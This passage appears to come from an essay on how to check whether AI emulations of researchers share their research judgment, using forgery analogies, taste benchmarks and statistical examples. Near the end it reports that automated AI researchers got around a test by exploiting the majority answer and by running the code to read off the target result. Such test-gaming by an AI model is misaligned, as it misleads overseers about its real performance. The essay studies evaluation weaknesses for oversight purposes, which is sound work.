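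*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured presentation and judgment separately. Six models wrote research proposals using only literature published through 2025. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of these proposals and human papers from 2026 on a scale of 0 to 100, without knowing which was which. The proposals trailed the papers by 4 points on presentation and 20 on expected success. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the papers by 12.5 points on presentation but trailed them by 9 on expected success. Anyone who judged these proposals by their presentation would therefore have overrated them. Several of the models were small or cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

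### The argument from forgery

The comparison with forgery can be stated as an argument:

1. Training rewards an emulated researcher for producing text like the person's.
2. A system can produce such text without having the person's research judgment.
3. Judges who compare its text with the person's respond mainly to features that training has already matched.
4. Therefore, their approval is weak evidence that the emulation has the person's judgment.
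5. People who can't check the emulation's work can safely rely on it only if it has that judgment.
6. Therefore, they need an independent check of its judgment before they rely on it.

The forgeries show that premise 2 can hold for paintings and documents. The copies of ChatGPT that sounded more like it while knowing less show that the premise can also hold for language models. Neither example shows that any particular emulated researcher lacks judgment. The argument is only about how much a reader's approval proves.

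Premise 1 describes how fine-tuning works. Developers adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the person's papers. The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = −[ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂) + … + ln p(wₙ)]

Here p(w₁) is the probability that the model assigned to the first word, and so on. Suppose a paper of 8,000 words explains its one decisive choice in 40 of them. Raising the probability of every word by 1 percent reduces the loss by 8,000 × ln 1.01, or about 80. Raising the probability of each of the 40 words from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces it by 40 × ln 5, or about 64. A slight improvement throughout the text therefore reduces the loss more than a large improvement in predicting the choice.

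But the training does reward both. A model that could infer why the researcher made one choice would better predict the next. With enough data and computing power, the easiest way to write like a good researcher may be to reason like one. This is a good reason to expect later emulations to have more of the researcher's judgment than a forger has of a painter's.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano described a judge like the one in premise 3. A human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur, perform the same task, and a second AI, Eva, guesses who produced each result. Training rewards Arthur for fooling Eva. Hugh has to complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that Arthur could copy. This would help with the blocks, because Hugh could stack them slowly. The scheme assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. If Eva can't distinguish a sound research plan from one that only looks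 sound, Arthur can be rewarded for the second kind, much as Van Meegeren fooled experts who had no test for his resin.

A check is more useful if it examines something the training did not target. X-rays exposed how Van Meegeren built up a face because he had copied only the surface. A researcher's papers likewise usually leave out the projects the person dropped, the results they distrusted and the order in which they ruled out mistakes. An emulation trained on the papers has had little direct practice at these decisions, so they are a good place to look for differences between the emulation and the researcher.

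The training record, which lists the texts and feedback that went into the model, is the closest thing an emulation has to a provenance. Examiners need it to tell whether the model has already seen the answers to a test. The model's own account is a poor substitute, like a seller's story about a painting. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models had to guess the hidden experiments in four safety papers. Two models said they recognised one of the papers, and the post at first reported this as memorisation. A commenter pointed out that one of the two, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out two months before the paper did.

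A complete training record can show that a model trained on every paper a person wrote, but not what the model learned from them.

The reference set can also become contaminated, as it did with Van Meegeren's Vermeers and Kujau's handwriting. If the person publishes papers the emulation helped write, and developers use them to train and judge the next version, that version will look more faithful because part of the standard came from its predecessor. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate set of work the person finished before the first emulation existed.

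### Where the comparison breaks down

Experts wanted to know who had painted the *Emmaus*. With an emulation's report, the developer knows the source, but it may be unclear whether the report reflects the emulated person's judgment. It may do so only to a degree, or more on some subjects than others. A forged Vermeer is a forgery however good it is, but an emulation with different and equally good judgment might serve its users just as well, which weakens premise 5. However, those users could no longer rely on the person's record and would have to test the emulation's judgment from scratch.

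In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks that an AI's concepts often don't need to match human ones exactly. An AI whose concept of honesty differed slightly from the human one could still be honest in the cases that matter. The match has to be closer in unfamiliar cases, such as deciding what counts as manipulation by a superintelligent AI. Such cases may have no objectively correct answer, only the answer people would reach by extending the concept in a human way. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* takes the more hopeful view that AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. That may be right, but people would still need a way to tell whether a particular system had succeeded.

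An emulation can mislead people without anyone intending deceit. Examiners' work is easier when developers are honest, because they will share their records and won't invent a source like "Mr H." But errors are harder to discover. Confessions helped to settle several of the forgery cases, and a developer who doesn't know that an emulation lacks judgment has nothing to confess. Training can also produce a close resemblance through far more attempts than a forger could make.

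Research can often be checked for truth, and this weakens the argument more than any other difference. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a computer can check it. If people can test all the results they use, they don't need to know whether the emulation shares anyone's judgment. But a lot of alignment research is harder to test. Researchers can't release an advanced model to find out whether it is safe, because it might kill people. They have to use indirect evidence, and interpreting it takes the kind of judgment that the emulation may not share.

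An examiner can also give an emulation a thousand new problems in an afternoon, whereas experts on Vermeer had only the pictures that turned up. This is an advantage only if the examiner has an independent way to mark the answers. William Henry Ireland also answered objections readily, by forging more papers. If the examiner only asks whether each answer sounds like the person, asking more questions won't correct the weakness of that test.

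### Checks that do not depend on style

One such check uses problems that people solved only after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. Examiners can also compare its choices with what happened later. In the experiment with the four safety papers, models saw each paper's main claim and could propose up to 64 further experiments. Together they found all eight hidden results of one paper but only two of the seven in another. Five of those seven concerned a single technique. Missing an experiment doesn't necessarily show poor judgment, because researchers could have supported the same claim in other ways.

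*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used a simpler test. It paired directions that 19 recent machine-learning papers recommended for future work with plausible ones from similar papers. Another model rewrote all the options in a standard form, which made the wording less of a clue. Eight models saw 80 pairs, each in both orders. They chose the recommended direction both times in 45 to 67.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. In a small pilot, people chose it 61 percent of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given 50 percent.

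Even this test can reward resemblance, because in 64 of the 80 pairs the recommended direction was closer in wording or content to the project description than the alternative was. A program that always picked the more similar option would score 80 percent, better than any of the models, without any research judgment. Trehan and Chopra found that the models weren't simply following this rule, but anyone who designs such a test should work out what a simple rule would score before attributing a high score to judgment.

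Agreeing with human choices is also different from having good judgment. In the *IdeaTaste* experiment, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the ideas in human papers most often but received the lowest ratings from reviewers. Other tests compare models' judgments with outcomes. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Their errors can be compared with those from simply predicting the last score or the best score so far. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses points in past AI projects where comparable attempts took different directions. A model has to pick the direction that later proved better, with everything after that point hidden. A high score on either test would be evidence of good judgment, but not evidence that the model had reproduced a particular person's judgment.

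Examiners can test whether an emulation has a particular person's judgment by using that person's unpublished decisions, such as the projects they dropped, the objections they made in confidential reviews and the errors they caught in students' drafts. Like Malone's use of the Privy Council registers, this is a documentary test, because it relies on records that were not used in training. The examiner gives the emulation only what the person knew at the time and asks it to choose. Neutral descriptions of the options make it harder for the emulation to succeed by recognising the person's phrasing.

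The result then needs a comparison, as shown by studies of "digital twins", models that use information about a person to predict that person's answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it on new ones. Its average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts such as age and education, and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

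The detailed information did raise the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants', from 0.15 for the versions that had only demographic facts to about 0.20. Both are low, but the difference suggests that the twins' answers reflected a little about the individuals that average accuracy didn't show. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires is not by itself evidence that a model reflects the individual, since it may only be predicting how people usually answer.

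### An example with forty decisions

Suppose an examiner collects 40 unpublished decisions by a researcher, each a choice between two options. An emulation of the researcher makes the same choice in 28 cases, or 70 percent. A colleague in the same field who is given the same decisions matches the researcher in 27.

The emulation's score now looks much less impressive. Most of the agreement could come from knowledge that any competent person in the field has, and a lead of one decision could easily be luck. With only 40 decisions, an emulation that scores 70 percent could have a true agreement rate from about 55 to 82 percent.

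The most informative cases are the 13 in which the researcher and the colleague chose differently, because general competence is less help in predicting them. The table shows two emulations that both score 28:

| | Matches where the colleague agreed with the researcher (27 cases) | Matches where the colleague disagreed (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation A | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Emulation B | 18 | 10 | 28 |

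Emulation A does no better than a coin toss on the 13 cases, so there is no sign that it has learned what is distinctive about this researcher. Emulation B matches the researcher on 10 of the 13, and a coin would do that well only about 5 percent of the time. B has therefore probably learned something particular to the researcher, though it is worse at the decisions on which both people agreed.

Forty decisions are too few for a firm answer. If an emulation really matched the researcher in 70 percent of disputed cases, the examiner would need about 47 such cases to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing its performance from chance at the usual significance level. At the rate of disagreement seen here, the examiner would have to collect about 145 decisions to get that many.

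People also don't always answer the same question the same way twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that accounted for this by dividing each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. On a general social survey, twins based on interviews scored 0.83 by this measure, compared with 0.74 for twins based on demographic facts alone. If the researcher in the example reconsidered the 40 decisions and repeated 34 of them, the emulation's adjusted score would be 28 ÷ 34, or 82 percent. The colleague's would be 79 percent, so the adjustment raises both scores without helping to distinguish the emulation from the colleague.

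Despite the colleague's score, the emulation could still be worth having if the colleague is also a good researcher and the emulation is equally good. To find out, the examiner would have to check which decisions turned out well. The 28 matches alone don't show that the emulation has this researcher's judgment or that its judgment is good.

### When a check becomes a training target

A check gives weaker evidence once developers use it to improve the emulation. Suppose they make 20 versions, each with a true match rate of 67.5 percent, the same as the colleague's. Each will match 27 of the 40 decisions on average, with chance typically moving the score by about three either way. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically match about 32. The developers may think this version clearly beats the colleague, but it would probably match only about 27 of 40 new decisions.

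This can happen without anyone training on the answers. Training on them directly is worse, because the model can learn the 40 answers or a quirk in how the examiner wrote the questions. Similarly, the alcohol test for old paint lost its value once Van Meegeren developed a paint to pass it. In both cases the test's errors are no longer independent, because someone has selected the work for passing it.

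Anthropic's automated researchers went further and looked for ways around the test. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weaker teacher model and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, another ran the code and read off the result the model was supposed to predict. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, which was possible only because people could still understand what the systems had done.

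Developers can protect a check by keeping the decisions secret and replacing each set after one use. Problems from after the training cutoff are easy to replace because researchers keep publishing. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, can move their cutoff forward as new papers appear. A single researcher's decisions are scarcer, and they stop being independent if the researcher asks the emulation for advice, since the two may then agree because the researcher took that advice. To keep the test useful, the researcher would have to write down each decision before seeing the emulation's recommendation.
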